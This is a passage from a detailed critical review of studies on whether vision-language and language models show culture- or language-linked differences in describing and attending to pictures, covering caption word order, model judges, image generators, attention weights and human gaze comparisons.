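This doesn't prove that Japanese and English writers choose the same content, because Miyazaki and Shimizu tried to make their captions resemble the English ones. When they used a direct translation of COCO's instructions, Japanese workers kept writing words such as "foreign" and "overseas", because the scenes looked exotic to them. Miyazaki and Shimizu then banned place names and nationalities and had other workers correct the captions. These workers changed 45,909 of the 132,500 captions and sometimes removed information about the setting. Some changed "a living room" to "a room" because they couldn't be certain what the family used it for.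 Any cultural difference in what people say about settings could have been larger before these corrections.

Miyazaki and Shimizu took their photographs from the training set of COCO, while the main experiment used the validation set. The control therefore used either a new sample or English and Japanese captions of different photographs. In the second case, the content part would also include any difference between the photographs.

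### Word order without a change of attention

Tajima and Duffield had made the same point about the fish experiment, arguing that Japanese grammar "virtually guarantees" that context comes first if the speaker mentions it at all. For example, one of VILA-JP's captions, kept in Japanese word order, reads roughly "in the image, dry soil field in, grass eating, zebras' herd appears". The words about the field come first because they modify the zebras. The natural English version is "a herd of zebras grazing in a dry field". Both sentences are about zebras, but the paper labels the Japanese one "background first".

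"Virtually guarantees" is a little too strong, though, because grammar makes one order much easier but still leaves the speaker some choice. GPT-4o's Japanese caption of the same photograph begins with several zebras and then mentions the grassland where they have gathered. Japanese allows this order because speakers can move the subject ahead of the place. In Tajima and Duffield's storytelling task, people also varied the order, putting the place before the main event in 82% of the Japanese descriptions, 51% of the Chinese and 44% of the English.

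Grammar doesn't always explain why a caption opens with the background. GPT-4o's Japanese description of the motorcycle photograph starts with the beach and mentions the motorcycle only in the second sentence. No rule of Japanese requires this order, and a faithful English translation would keep it. The order might reflect a convention for describing photographs in Japanese, or a difference in what the model treats as the photograph's subject.

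The translation control is limited as evidence about models because the human captions are single sentences, so it mostly measures word order within a sentence. GPT-4o's captions often run to several sentences, so subtracting 13.21 points from its gap of 8.84 would not show that nothing is left. The next step is to translate GPT-4o's own Japanese captions into English and score them again, but Sabir and colleagues report this only for human captions. Until someone does this, word order is enough to explain the models' gap but has not been shown to cause it.

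### Separating language from culture

As in the fish experiment, comparing only Japanese and English can't separate language from culture. Sabir and colleagues added Spanish, in which 19.12% of GPT-4o's captions of the 5,000 photographs opened with the background, almost the same as in English. They took this as support for a Western pattern, but the grammatical explanation predicts the same result, because Spanish, like English, normally puts the verb before the object. Neither explanation predicts the result on a set of photographs from Japan, where the Spanish figure was 67.60%, closer to the Japanese 73.37% than to the English 57.60%.

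Turkish would be a better test, because it is verb-final like Japanese but has few speakers in East Asia. If grammar is responsible, Turkish captions should open with the background about as often as Japanese ones. Comparing Korean and Mandarin would also help, because their speakers share much of the supposed East Asian culture but the two languages differ in word order.

Psychologists have tried this approach with people. In *Does Language Matter?*, Rhode, Voyer and Gleibs (2016) compared Korean and Chinese speakers. Earlier researchers had assumed that both groups had the same holistic attention. Rhode and colleagues expected Korean, whose grammar resembles Japanese, to direct more attention to the background than Chinese does. They found differences between East Asian groups and think language may be the reason.

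An experiment in *Language structure shapes visual cognition* (2026) is a closer parallel to changing a model's prompt language. In it, 115 students who spoke both Japanese and English unscrambled sentences in one of the two languages. They then looked at three photographs of a café, ordered either from the outside to the interior to a hamburger or in reverse, and rated how easy they were to see and understand. After the Japanese sentences, the broad-to-specific order averaged 6.11 out of 7, and the reverse averaged 4.31. After the English sentences, the averages were 5.44 and 4.88, and the difference was not significant.

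The students were randomly assigned to a language, so culture can't explain this interaction. The interaction was small, accounting for about 5% of the variation by the measure used for the change-detection experiments. The study used a single café, nearly all the students were native Japanese speakers, and the ratings don't show where anyone looked. The result suggests that using a language can briefly affect which order of pictures feels easy, a much weaker claim than saying that grammar determines attention.

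Grammar is also unlikely to fully explain the differences in people's attention. *Cultural differences in visual attention emerge in infancy* reports on 45 infants in Japan and 52 in the United States, all 15 months old. The Japanese infants looked at the background of cartoon videos twice as long as the American infants. Children of that age hardly form sentences, although they have heard many. Japanese people may well attend more to backgrounds, even if the first words of a Japanese caption are poor evidence of it.

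### The judge against native speakers

Sabir and colleagues had three native Japanese speakers classify captions of 200 random COCO photographs and compared the speakers' ratings with those of two model judges.

| Captions rated "holistic" | Native speakers | GPT-4o | OpenAI's o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VILA-JP | 15.33% | 19.50% | 19.00% |
| GPT-4o, Japanese | 17.75% | 29.00% | 26.50% |

The paper presents this as confirmation that GPT-4o tends to write holistic descriptions in Japanese, but the native speakers put more than 82% of those descriptions in the other class. They also saw little difference between the two models, 2.4 points compared with the 9.5 found by the GPT-4o judge. The second model judge agrees more with GPT-4o than with the native speakers, but both judges come from OpenAI and may share the same errors.

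There are reasons to doubt the human ratings too. Three people rating 200 captions give 600 ratings, but 17.75% of 600 is 106.5, which isn't a whole number, so some ratings may be missing. The table also doesn't report how often the three raters agreed, which matters because even the task's definition is awkward.

A simple model shows what the judge's error could do to the main result. Suppose that the judge recognises every background-first caption but also wrongly adds a fraction $f$ of the object-first ones. If the true share is $p$, the judge reports

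$$q=p+(1-p)f.$$

With $q$ = 0.29 and $p$ = 0.1775, $f$ is about 0.137, or roughly one object-first caption in seven. Correcting for this error rate across the 5,000 photographs lowers GPT-4o's Japanese share from 28.64% to 17.3%. If the judge makes the same error in English, the English share falls from 19.80% to 7.1% and the gap grows slightly, to 10.2 points. If it makes the error only in Japanese, the English share stays at 19.80%, which is higher than the corrected Japanese share.

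Nobody rated the English captions by hand, so there is no way to tell which of these cases is true. The judge's Japanese labels changed more when its examples changed, which is reason to suspect that its errors differ between the languages. The same doubt applies to the translation control. Some of the 13.21 points that follow the language may come from how the judge labels Japanese text rather than from Japanese word order, and neither of these is an effect of attention.

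The captions printed in the paper suggest that the trouble lies in the labels. One caption by VILA-JP describes a woman flying a kite near a garden in bloom. The Japanese mentions the garden first, and the caption is labelled "background first". Another, about a red umbrella outside a white building, has the same kind of sentence and mentions the building first, but it is labelled "object first". A third opens with several elephants but is labelled "background first". It isn't clear whether the judge or the researchers assigned these labels, but no consistent rule about what comes first could produce all three.

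### Photographs taken in Japan

The background-first share of GPT-4o's Japanese captions was 26.10% for 1,000 COCO photographs and 73.37% for 1,000 photographs taken in Japan. Sabir and colleagues attribute the difference to the cultural origin of the images, and write that Japanese or East Asian scenes naturally elicit more holistic descriptions. The table gives GPT-4o's shares for all their sets of photographs, with balanced examples.

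| Photographs | English | Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, filtered (1,000) | 20.80% | 26.10% |
| COCO, unfiltered (1,000) | 26.20% | 35.50% |
| Heron-Bench, Japanese (21) | 27.91% | 53.49% |
| JA-VLM, Japanese (42) | 19.05% | 61.90% |
| Hand-picked, Japanese (1,000) | 57.60% | 73.37% |

Most of the jump also occurs in English, where the share rises by 36.8 points, compared with 47.3 in Japanese, so a Japanese way of describing Japanese scenes can't be the main cause. The photographs themselves must differ, and the way the researchers selected them is a good explanation.

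The photographs came from a collection of 6,435 by one photographer. Removing those with screens, posters or signs, and then duplicates, left 3,759. From these, 1,000 were chosen by hand so that scenes with a prominent background and scenes with a prominent object had "the same ratio". If that means equal numbers, about half the captions should open with the background, whatever country the photographs show. The English shares for the three models tested are all between 54% and 60%. The COCO photographs had instead passed a filter for clear objects, so comparing the two sets reveals more about how the photographs were selected than about Japan.

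The two smaller sets, which other researchers compiled, show the same pattern. The JA-VLM photographs show things commonly found in Japan, but GPT-4o's English captions of them open with the background in 19.05% of cases, no more often than for COCO. Japanese subject matter alone doesn't seem to make English captions more likely to open with the background.

In Japanese, the shares for these sets are much higher, and the gap between the languages is far wider than for COCO. This could be a real combined effect of Japanese scenes and the Japanese language. But 61.90% is only 26 of 42 captions, and the judge counted 16 when given the random examples. Because the count depends so much on which examples the judge gets, the result needs a larger sample and human raters.

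### A Japanese-trained model and the authors' conclusion

Sabir and colleagues conclude that models absorb the structure of a language and also reproduce cultural behaviour from their training data. The claim about language structure fits the translation control well. VILA-JP should be the most relevant model for the claim about culture, because its developers set out to build it from Japanese material. Yet its captions open with the background less often than GPT-4o's Japanese captions or those of Japanese writers. The paper attributes this to an English bias in VILA-JP, but few possible results could then count against the hypothesis, since a high rate would have been read as Japanese culture and a low rate is read as English influence.

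VILA-JP was an imperfect test in any case, because it had learned to discuss pictures partly from text written by the model it was being compared with, and it may have trained on some of the test photographs. *Constructing Multimodal Datasets from Scratch* (Sasagawa, Maeda and colleagues, 2024) reports that the main training stage used about 12 million English and 12 million Japanese examples, and the next stage used 358,000 English and 369,000 Japanese. Of the Japanese examples in that later stage, 156,000 were generated by OpenAI models from COCO images. Another 12,000 were conversations that GPT-4o wrote about photographs of Japan, which came from the same collection as the hand-picked test set.

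Sabir and colleagues also conclude that larger models reproduce the cultural pattern better, but their Japanese results come from three models that differ in developer and training data as well as size. The only comparison within a model family is in English, where the 12-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3 score 13.78% and 13.54%. The researchers did not test the smaller version in Japanese.

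They mention the lack of capable Japanese models as a limitation, which has since eased. *Jagle* (2026) introduces a Japanese training set of about 9.2 million examples and a 9-billion-parameter model that performs comparably to Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B in Japanese. But its developers also produced many of the examples with other models and by translation. A better Japanese model of this kind would write better captions, but testing it still couldn't show what a model learns from Japanese people's own descriptions.

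## An American and a Chinese model given the psychologists' picture tasks

If a model picks up culture from its training data or from the people who tune it, a Chinese company's model might describe pictures more holistically than an American one, even when both answer in English. In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave tasks from cultural psychology to models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Baidu, with every prompt in both English and Chinese.

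The title refers to two common assumptions. The "instrumental" view is that a model reflects the culture of its developers. The "substitutive" view is that a model can stand in for a bilingual person and shows Chinese habits of thought when the prompt is in Chinese. Hu and colleagues reject both views and conclude that models have a "machine culture" of their own.

The study used eight tasks, four on cognitive style and four on emotion. OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 answered questions and described pictures. For drawing tasks, the researchers used the image generators DALL-E 3, from OpenAI, and iRAG-1.0, from Baidu. They ran each task 100 times for each of the four combinations of model origin and language, with a setting that let the answers vary between runs.

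Two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max, judged the drawings, and two more, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, analysed the descriptions. Pairing an American judge with a Chinese one is a sensible precaution, but nobody compared the judges' counts with counts made by a person.

| Average | American models | Chinese models | English prompts | Chinese prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background objects in a description | 8.66 | 12.31 | 10.90 | 10.06 |
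| Extra objects in a drawn landscape | 11.53 | 8.10 | 8.91 | 10.71 |
| Height of the horizon (% of the picture) | 52.1 | 50.8 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
| Preference for relational word pairs | 8.10 | 6.04 | 7.04 | 7.10 |

Hu and colleagues expected a holistic style to produce a higher value in every row. The Chinese models have higher values only for descriptions, and Chinese prompts produce clearly higher values only for the objects in drawings.

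### Describing the fish scene

The description task adapts the fish experiment. The models had to describe in detail what they saw in the picture. The paper calls the measure a total object count, but according to the scoring instructions in its appendix, the judge is supposed to leave out the three large fish at the front and count only the other animals, plants and things. The figures are therefore counts of background objects, and they don't depend on word order, unlike the background-first shares that Sabir and colleagues reported.

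However, the measure leaves out the focal fish. A description that names nine background objects gets the same score whether it spends a paragraph on the three fish or barely mentions them. Masuda and Nisbett counted statements about both the fish and the background.

Length makes this a serious problem. If a description contains $L$ details and a share $s$ of them are background objects, the count is

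$$B=sL.$$

ERNIE's count is 42% higher than GPT-4o's, a gap that would arise if ERNIE included 42% more details overall and divided them between fish and background as GPT-4o does. An 8% difference in total details would be enough to produce the gap between English and Chinese prompts. Hu and colleagues suspect that English prompts produce wordier answers, but they don't report how long the descriptions were.

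Another of their tasks supports this suspicion. When the models described their "ideal state", English prompts produced more words for excited feelings than Chinese prompts (1.50 against 0.44 on average), but also more words for calm ones (2.83 against 1.90). According to research on people, Americans should favour excitement and East Asians calm, so a cultural shift should have raised one count and lowered the other. ERNIE also used more words of both kinds than GPT-4o. The model and the prompt language that led to more background objects therefore also led to more emotional words of both kinds, as one would expect if the answers were longer. Comparing the number of background details with the number of details about the focal fish would largely remove the effect of length.

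Hu and colleagues call the higher count under English prompts a "cultural reversal", but it isn't clear what is being reversed. Their human baseline for this task compares Japanese people with Americans, while their prompts are in Chinese and English. A lower count under Chinese prompts matches Tajima and Duffield's finding that Chinese speakers mentioned fewer peripheral items than English speakers.

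### Drawing a landscape

Masuda, Gonzalez, Kwan and Nisbett introduced the drawing task in 2008. In *Culture and the Mind*, Masuda, Wang and colleagues (2012) treat a high horizon as a sign of holistic attention because it leaves room for a wide area of the scene. East Asian painters traditionally used a bird's-eye view, which puts the horizon near the top. Western linear perspective fixes the viewer at the level of the subject, so the painter includes only what could be seen from there. The 2008 study found higher horizons in East Asian landscape paintings than in Western ones, and the same difference between landscapes drawn by East Asian and American students. The researchers also compared photographs, and Gonzalez reports in *Culture and aesthetic preference* that Japanese participants zoomed out to show a person in context, whereas Americans zoomed in on the face.

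In *Examining cultural drifts in artworks through history and development* (2014), Nand, Masuda and colleagues asked secondary students to draw a landscape with at least a tree, a house, a person and a horizon. On average, the 196 Japanese students placed the horizon at 58.6% of the paper's height, and the 168 Canadian students placed it at 45.8%.

Hu and colleagues gave the image generators nearly the same instructions, with a river added. In pictures 1,024 pixels high, DALL-E placed the horizon 13.7 pixels higher than iRAG did. The difference is statistically significant and goes against the human pattern, but it is only 1.3% of the picture's height, compared with 12.8% between the two groups of students. Both generators put the horizon close to the middle, between the Japanese and Canadian averages. The paper doesn't establish that the judges can locate a horizon to within 14 pixels.

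Expressed in standard deviations, the gap looks more important than it is. For the generators,

$$d=\frac{1.34}{3.97}\approx 0.34,$$

with both numbers in percent of the picture's height. The students' gap is about 0.72 by the same formula, so the generators seem to differ about half as much as the students do. But the students' drawings varied far more, with a spread of about 17.8% of the paper's height. Measured against that spread, the generators' gap is only 0.08. Repeated runs of one model resemble each other much more than drawings by different people do, so the two effect sizes are not comparable.

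Changing the prompt language moved the horizon by less than 7 pixels, with English prompts producing slightly higher horizons. Hu and colleagues report a p-value of 0.96 for this difference, but their test statistic of −1.67 corresponds to about 0.096. The difference is not significant at either value.

The number of objects changed more. DALL-E drew 3.4 more extra objects than iRAG, and Chinese prompts led to 1.8 more than English ones. The number also varied much more from picture to picture for DALL-E than for iRAG, and for Chinese prompts than for English ones, so the pictures DALL-E drew from Chinese prompts may account for much of both differences.

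The researchers also matched the language of the judges' instructions to the language of the prompt. They could have used the same instructions for every picture, since a picture of a house by a river has no language. Some of the 1.8 objects may therefore come from how Gemini and Qwen respond to counting instructions written in Chinese.

The human baseline for objects is less consistent than the one for horizons. Nand and colleagues found it hard to count objects in free drawings because the quality of the drawings varied, so they gave other students 30 ready-made pieces for a collage. Japanese and Canadian secondary students used about the same number of pieces, though in ninth grade the Canadians used more. Japanese primary-school children and university students used more pieces than Canadians at the same level.

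The height at which people draw the horizon also depends on their age and art training. *Holistic Versus Analytic Expressions in Artworks* (Senzaki, Masuda and Nand, 2014) reports that Japanese children placed it higher than Canadian children overall (48% against 28% of the picture's height), but the two groups did not differ in first grade, when most children did not yet understand what a horizon is. *Culture and Attention* reports that Mongolian children's horizons rose from 27% in first grade to about 60% from fourth grade on. The Japanese government promoted Western painting in the late 19th century, and Nand and colleagues found that horizons in Japanese landscapes fell in that period. From 1900 to 1949, Japanese and Western paintings did not differ in horizon height.

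A generator trained on pictures could learn such conventions without looking at a scene in any particular way. In this task it receives only a written request, so it has no picture to attend to. Different models did the describing and the drawing, so ERNIE can describe many background objects and iRAG can draw few without either being inconsistent. Hu and colleagues nevertheless regard the mismatch between descriptions and drawings as a lack of coherence across pictures and text.

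### An average that hides two opposite shifts

In the word-grouping task, the models chose the two items that belong together from sets such as seagull, sky and dog. East Asians more often pair the seagull with the sky, a relational pair, and Americans more often pair it with the dog, because both are animals. GPT-4o preferred relational pairs more than ERNIE did. The prompt language seemed to make no difference, with averages of 7.10 in Chinese and 7.04 in English.

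Hu and colleagues report ERNIE's averages separately, as 5.30 in Chinese and 6.78 in English. Since each overall average covers the same number of runs from both models, GPT-4o's averages follow:

$$2\times7.10-5.30=8.90 \text{ in Chinese},\qquad 2\times7.04-6.78=7.30 \text{ in English}.$$

GPT-4o shifted by 1.60 points in the direction found in people, and ERNIE by 1.48 points in the opposite direction. The researchers describe the language effect as absent overall and discuss ERNIE's shift as a reversal, but GPT-4o's shift is just as large. Language therefore affected both models. A researcher who had tested only GPT-4o would probably have reported that Chinese prompts make models more relational.

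### One model per country

The researchers chose the prompt language for each run, so the comparison of languages is an experiment on these particular models. They could not assign country in the same way, and GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 also differ in training data and tuning. Either difference could make one model name more rocks and plants.

More runs can't solve this. Suppose that the averages of different models from one country vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_m$, and repeated runs of the same model vary with $\sigma_r$. If researchers test $m$ models and run each $r$ times, the uncertainty of the country's average is

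$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_m^2}{m}+\frac{\sigma_r^2}{mr}}.$$

Going from 100 runs to 10,000 makes the second term tiny but leaves the first unchanged. With one model per country, $\sigma_m$ can't be estimated. The paper's very small p-values show that GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 reliably differ on these prompts, but not that American and Chinese models differ in general.

The same reasoning applies to the prompts. Hu and colleagues used a single wording for each task and acknowledge that models can be very sensitive to wording. Running one question a hundred times is more like asking one person a hundred times than asking a hundred people.

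### Is there a machine culture?

Hu and colleagues define machine culture by three features. Its outputs come from statistical patterns in text rather than experience, they change unstably with the prompt, and they mix contradictory tendencies from many cultures. The researchers stress that the term doesn't refer to beliefs or values that a model holds.

Their negative conclusion fits the data fairly well, since neither the country of origin nor the prompt language produced a consistent "East Asian" or "Western" pattern in these models. But the failure of these two explanations is not evidence for a third, and a culture in the ordinary sense is something its members share. The two models differed sharply in how many objects they described, and prompting in Chinese shifted their word groupings in opposite directions, so a simpler reading is that each product has its own tendencies.

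The emotional tasks give the best evidence that the two models have something in common. Asked how often they would ideally feel various emotions, the models tended to rate both excited and calm feelings highly. With English prompts, ERNIE gave calm positive feelings the maximum average of 5.00 in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues attribute this to feedback training, which rewards a cheerful and helpful manner. That explanation is plausible but untested, because they didn't compare the models before and after such training. A cheerful manner also doesn't explain why one model names more plants behind a fish than the other does.

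### More holistic answers in text

Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about prompt language. They gave GPT-4 and ERNIE 3.5 the same questions in English and Chinese, 100 times in each language, and found more holistic answers in Chinese from both models. Dolan (2026), in *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently*, describes the tasks on cognitive style:

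- The models read short stories about people's behaviour and rated how far personality or the situation had caused it. In Chinese, they put more weight on the situation.
- They judged arguments that were logically valid but had absurd conclusions. One went from "all things made of plants are healthy" and "cigarettes are made of plants" to the conclusion that cigarettes are healthy. In Chinese, the models were more likely to reject such arguments.
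- They estimated the chance of surprising changes, such as two fighting kindergarteners becoming lovers as adults. In Chinese, they gave higher probabilities.

Answers in Chinese also more often said that the right answer depends on the situation, or gave a range instead of a single number. The researchers described the effects as medium to large by the standards of behavioural science. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a more practical test, in which GPT recommended an insurance slogan about the reader's family when asked in Chinese and one about the reader's own peace of mind when asked in English.

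None of the tasks on cognitive style involved describing a picture. A model can learn from Chinese text that writers often explain behaviour by circumstances without naming more of the plants behind a fish when it answers in Chinese. Research on people gives no reason to expect the two to go together, since different measures of holistic style hardly agree even in the same person. Both papers can therefore be right about their own tasks.

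The two studies partly agree on the task they share, which asks about the causes of behaviour. Hu and colleagues used a story about a coworker who was always late. In Chinese, the models rated individual causes slightly lower (4.68 against 4.74) and collective causes slightly higher (3.05 against 2.93). Both shifts match the human pattern, but only ERNIE rated individual causes lower. Some of the remaining disagreement may come from the models, because Lu and colleagues tested earlier versions. They warned that other versions might behave differently.

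### A retest with eight models

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, doubt that the results of Lu and colleagues are general. They point out that several of the original tasks had only 4 to 12 questions. They tested four models from American companies and four from Chinese companies, including GPT-4.1 and ERNIE 4.5, with 30 to 60 questions in each of their four main experiments. Neither prompt language nor country of origin had a consistent overall effect. Prompt language affected a few models on particular tasks. It affected GPT on two tasks, and ERNIE on one task and on an additional task in which overlapping circles represent relationships between people.

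This design is much better for comparing countries than one with a single model from each. It has weaknesses as a test of the earlier language effect. Lu and colleagues had not released their questions, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones based on the same psychological scales. They also required the models to explain their answers, which could change the answers.

The most serious problem concerns the stories about people's behaviour. In both languages, Sun and Wang told the models to answer as an "average Chinese person". Lu and colleagues had already found that such an instruction makes English answers resemble Chinese ones. If they were right, the instruction should have removed most of the difference Sun and Wang were looking for, so finding little difference on this task is no evidence against Lu and colleagues' finding. The objection doesn't obviously apply to the other tasks, where the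 effects were also small or absent.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o, ERNIE 4.5 and DALL-E 3 are no longer current, and the models that Lu and colleagues tested are even older. No one seems to have published a repeat of the fish description or landscape drawing task with models released in 2026. The earlier results may not apply to those models, because the length of a model's descriptions and how it responds to different languages can change with each version.

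*Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (Wang, Chersoni and Huang, April 2026) reports a related test that uses language about space instead of pictures. It draws on 6,400 responses from 320 native speakers about the words "this" and "that" and their Chinese equivalents. English speakers reliably distinguished near things from far ones but had trouble taking another person's perspective. Chinese speakers switched perspectives easily but tolerated more ambiguity about distance. Five language models showed no such difference between the languages and did not reliably distinguish near from far. The study tested people and models on the same task in both languages, whereas the fish description task has no such human baseline for Chinese.

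## Testing what models attend to without using captions

A model's caption depends on grammar and conventions of description as well as on what the model takes from the picture. Researchers can avoid this by examining the model's attention weights, by changing part of the picture and seeing how the answer changes, or by giving the model a task that psychologists designed for people. The model can then answer with one word or a number, so word order has little effect.

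### The share of weight on the object

An attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how much token $i$ draws on token $j$. To see whether a model favours the focal object, a researcher can add up the weights on the visual tokens that cover the object and compare their share with the object's share of the picture:

$$R=\frac{\sum_{j\in O}\alpha_{ij}\,\big/\,\sum_{j\in V}\alpha_{ij}}{|O|\,/\,|V|}.$$

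Here $V$ is the set of all visual tokens and $O$ is the set of tokens that cover the object. If a motorcycle covers 20% of the picture and gets 35% of the weight, its ratio is 0.35/0.20 = 1.75. The background's ratio is then 0.65/0.80, or about 0.81. A ratio of 1 means the object's share of the weight equals its share of the picture.

If models followed the pattern claimed for people, the object's ratio for the same picture would be lower with a Japanese prompt than with an English one, or lower in East Asian models than in American ones.

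The attention weights shouldn't come from a caption, because a model processing the word "bird" tends to put weight on the patches that show the bird. A caption that opens with the beach would start with more weight on the beach, so word order would affect the measurement again. It is safer to ask a question with a one-word answer and measure the weights just before the model gives it.

### Weight that does nothing

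Even then, a large weight can be misleading. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the open model LLaVA-1.5-7B gives some visual tokens a lot of weight whatever word it is processing. In one picture, the same unrelated patches stood out for both "knife" and "cup". Kang and colleagues call these visual sink tokens. The tokens' vectors have extreme values in the same two positions as the vector for the marker that opens every text. Language models also give that marker a lot of weight but hardly use it.

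Blocking the flow of information from the sink tokens to the text left the model's performance about the same, whereas blocking the same number of random visual tokens clearly reduced it.

Most sink tokens are in the background, so they make a model look more holistic than it is. Suppose that 30 of the background's 65 percentage points in the motorcycle example go to a few sink tokens. Without them, the object has 35 of the remaining 70 points, and its ratio rises from 1.75 to about 2.5. Two models could differ this much just because one puts more attention on sink tokens. If one model were Chinese and the other American, the gap could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference.

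*What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) reports that these tokens are nearly identical across images (similarity above 0.95) even before the language model's first layer, so they can't contain much about a particular beach. They start to behave as sinks only after the second layer, which means the ratio can also change between layers for reasons unrelated to the picture.

Attention also differs between heads. Kang and colleagues found that some heads concentrate weight on the patches relevant to the question, while others scatter it. They moved weight from the sinks to the other visual tokens. Doing this only in the heads that focus on the image slightly improved the model's answers, but doing it in every head left the model unable to answer at all. An average over all heads therefore mixes components with very different functions.

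A better measure also takes account of what a token passes on. If $x_j$ is the token's vector and $W$ the matrix that a head applies to it, the size of its contribution is

$$c_{ij}=\lVert\alpha_{ij}\,x_jW\rVert.$$

Sink tokens receive large attention weights but contribute little to a model's output. Other researchers use attribution scores, which trace a model's output back to parts of its input. According to *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026), attribution scores from CLIP can predict which parts of a scene people prefer to look at while they listen to a sentence.

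### Comparing models with human gaze

*Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* (Christian, Haputhanthri and colleagues, 2026) compared attention weights with the gaze of 49 undergraduates who viewed 200 COCO photographs. Twenty-two of the students described the scene, and 27 said what a person in it was paying attention to. The researchers trained four small captioning models on the same data, combining two types of vision encoder with two types of text decoder.

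The researchers used the average correlation between two students' gaze as the upper limit on how well a model could match the students, and it was only about 0.25 for descriptions. Models with an LSTM decoder, an older design, reached 81 to 89% of the limit across the two tasks. Models with a transformer decoder reached 47 to 74%, even though the researchers used whichever of the 32 attention heads matched the students best.

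However, the LSTM models spread their weight almost evenly over 195 of the 196 patches, while the students' gaze covered the equivalent of 18 patches in one task and 26 in the other. A map as even as the models' would give a ratio close to 1 for almost any object. The same model's attention can therefore look quite human when measured by the correlation, which depends only on how the locations rank, even though the ratio shows almost no preference for the object.

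All four models learned from the same captions, so culture can't explain the gap between them. An American and a Chinese model with different designs could differ just as much for the same technical reasons. Studies of prompt language can use the effect of the task for comparison. In the transformer models, the weight maps for the two tasks correlated at only about 0.35, compared with 0.66 for the students' gaze. If switching from English to Japanese changed a model's map much less than switching tasks did, the effect of language would be small.

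Some researchers instead ask a model to predict where people will look. *Comparing Human Gaze and Vision-Language Model Attention in Safety-Relevant Environments* (Wang and Vallejo, 2026) found that GPT-4o's predictions broadly matched the gaze of ten people viewing 33 scenes. This method tests how well a model can predict human gaze, but it doesn't show which parts of the picture the model itself uses.

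*UIGaze* (2026) reports the same kind of test with nine models and 1,980 screenshots of user interfaces. GPT-5.4's predictions had a correlation of 0.408 with human gaze, compared with 0.344 for Claude Opus 4.6, 0.337 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Plus and 0.144 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The American models differed from each other far more than Claude did from Qwen, so in a comparison with one model per country, either country's model could have scored higher, depending on which models were chosen.

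### Viewers from several cultures

Tests of whether models attend to the same things as humans often use gaze data from young Westerners. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) includes gaze recordings of people looking at faces. These recordings come mostly from Western adults aged 19 to 24, and the paper warns that the patterns may not hold for other populations.

Čeněk and his co-workers' recordings cover a wider range, with 408 students in seven cultural samples. *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) used them to test saliency models, which predict where people look but take no text and so are not VLMs. One of them, UNISAL, was trained on recordings of human attention. Its score is the percentage of pairs in which it ranks a place that a viewer looked at above a place where people looked in other pictures. UNISAL scored 73.6%, compared with 50% for chance.

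UNISAL's score was 6.0 points lower for the Taiwanese students than for everyone else. The score of a map that only marks the centre of every picture was also 5.7 points lower for them. The remaining 0.3 points are well within chance, with a standard error of 0.5, so the gap is little evidence of a bias in UNISAL against East Asian viewers. The Taiwanese students seem to have looked less at the centre, but their laboratory also used a different eye tracker, which could have contributed.

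A VLM could take the same test with prompts in Chinese and Czech. If $A$ is the agreement between its attention map in one language and one group's gaze, the cultural hypothesis predicts that

$$(A_{\text{Chinese, Taiwan}}-A_{\text{Czech, Taiwan}})-(A_{\text{Chinese, Czechia}}-A_{\text{Czech, Czechia}})>0.$$

Switching the prompt from Czech to Chinese should improve the model's match with Taiwanese viewers' gaze more than its match with Czech viewers' gaze. Each bracket in the formula compares two maps on the same recordings, so most of the effect of using different eye trackers should cancel out. Nobody seems to have published this comparison, or any other between a VLM's attention in different languages and the gaze of viewers from different cultures.

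Any difference might be small. Sirotkina found that American viewers of different ages, races and political views look at much the same places but for different lengths of time. In the student recordings, a classifier separating Ghanaian and Turkish viewers from German and Czech ones scored 0.92 using how long they looked and 0.72 using where they looked (chance is 0.5). An attention map doesn't record how long a look lasts, so it can't reproduce the clearer difference.

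### Changing part of the picture

To find out whether a model uses the background, a researcher can change it and see what happens to the answer. Suppose a model gives the answer $a$ to the question $q$ about a picture $v$. With $v_B$ for the picture with a blurred background and $v_O$ for the one with a blurred object, the two effects are

$$D_B=\ln\frac{p(a\mid v,q)}{p(a\mid v_B,q)},\qquad D_O=\ln\frac{p(a\mid v,q)}{p(a\mid v_O,q)}.$$

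For example, a model might identify the vehicle on the beach as a motorcycle with a probability of 0.90. If this falls to 0.30 when the motorcycle is blurred and 0.80 when the beach is blurred, $D_O$ is 1.10 and $D_B$ is 0.12, so the background accounts for about 10% of the total. If the same test in Japanese gave probabilities of 0.90, 0.30 and 0.60, the background would account for about 27%. A gap like this over many pictures would count as a cultural difference in the expected direction, regardless of the model's captions.

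The test needs some controls. The background usually covers more of the picture than the object, so blurring the background removes more information. Kang and colleagues' comparison with random tokens suggests also blurring random areas of the same size. The model should answer with letters, such as A for motorcycle and B for boat, because "motorcycle" may be one token in English and several in Japanese.

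Replacing the background, for example by putting a motorcycle in a kitchen, gives the model misleading information, whereas blurring it only removes information. In the fish experiment, a wrong background hurt the Japanese students' recognition much more than a missing one, so a study of models should include both tests.

Blocking visual tokens inside the model, as Kang and colleagues did, is less suitable for measuring reliance on the background, because the tokens for a motorcycle, for example, may already contain information about the beach behind it. But their result does mean that reliance can't be inferred from attention weights alone, since a model can put a lot of weight on background patches without relying on them.

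Researchers often can't see the probabilities that commercial models assign to answers. They can estimate these probabilities by asking the same question repeatedly and counting the answers, but 100 repetitions still leave a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, which is larger than many plausible effects.

### Recognition and change detection

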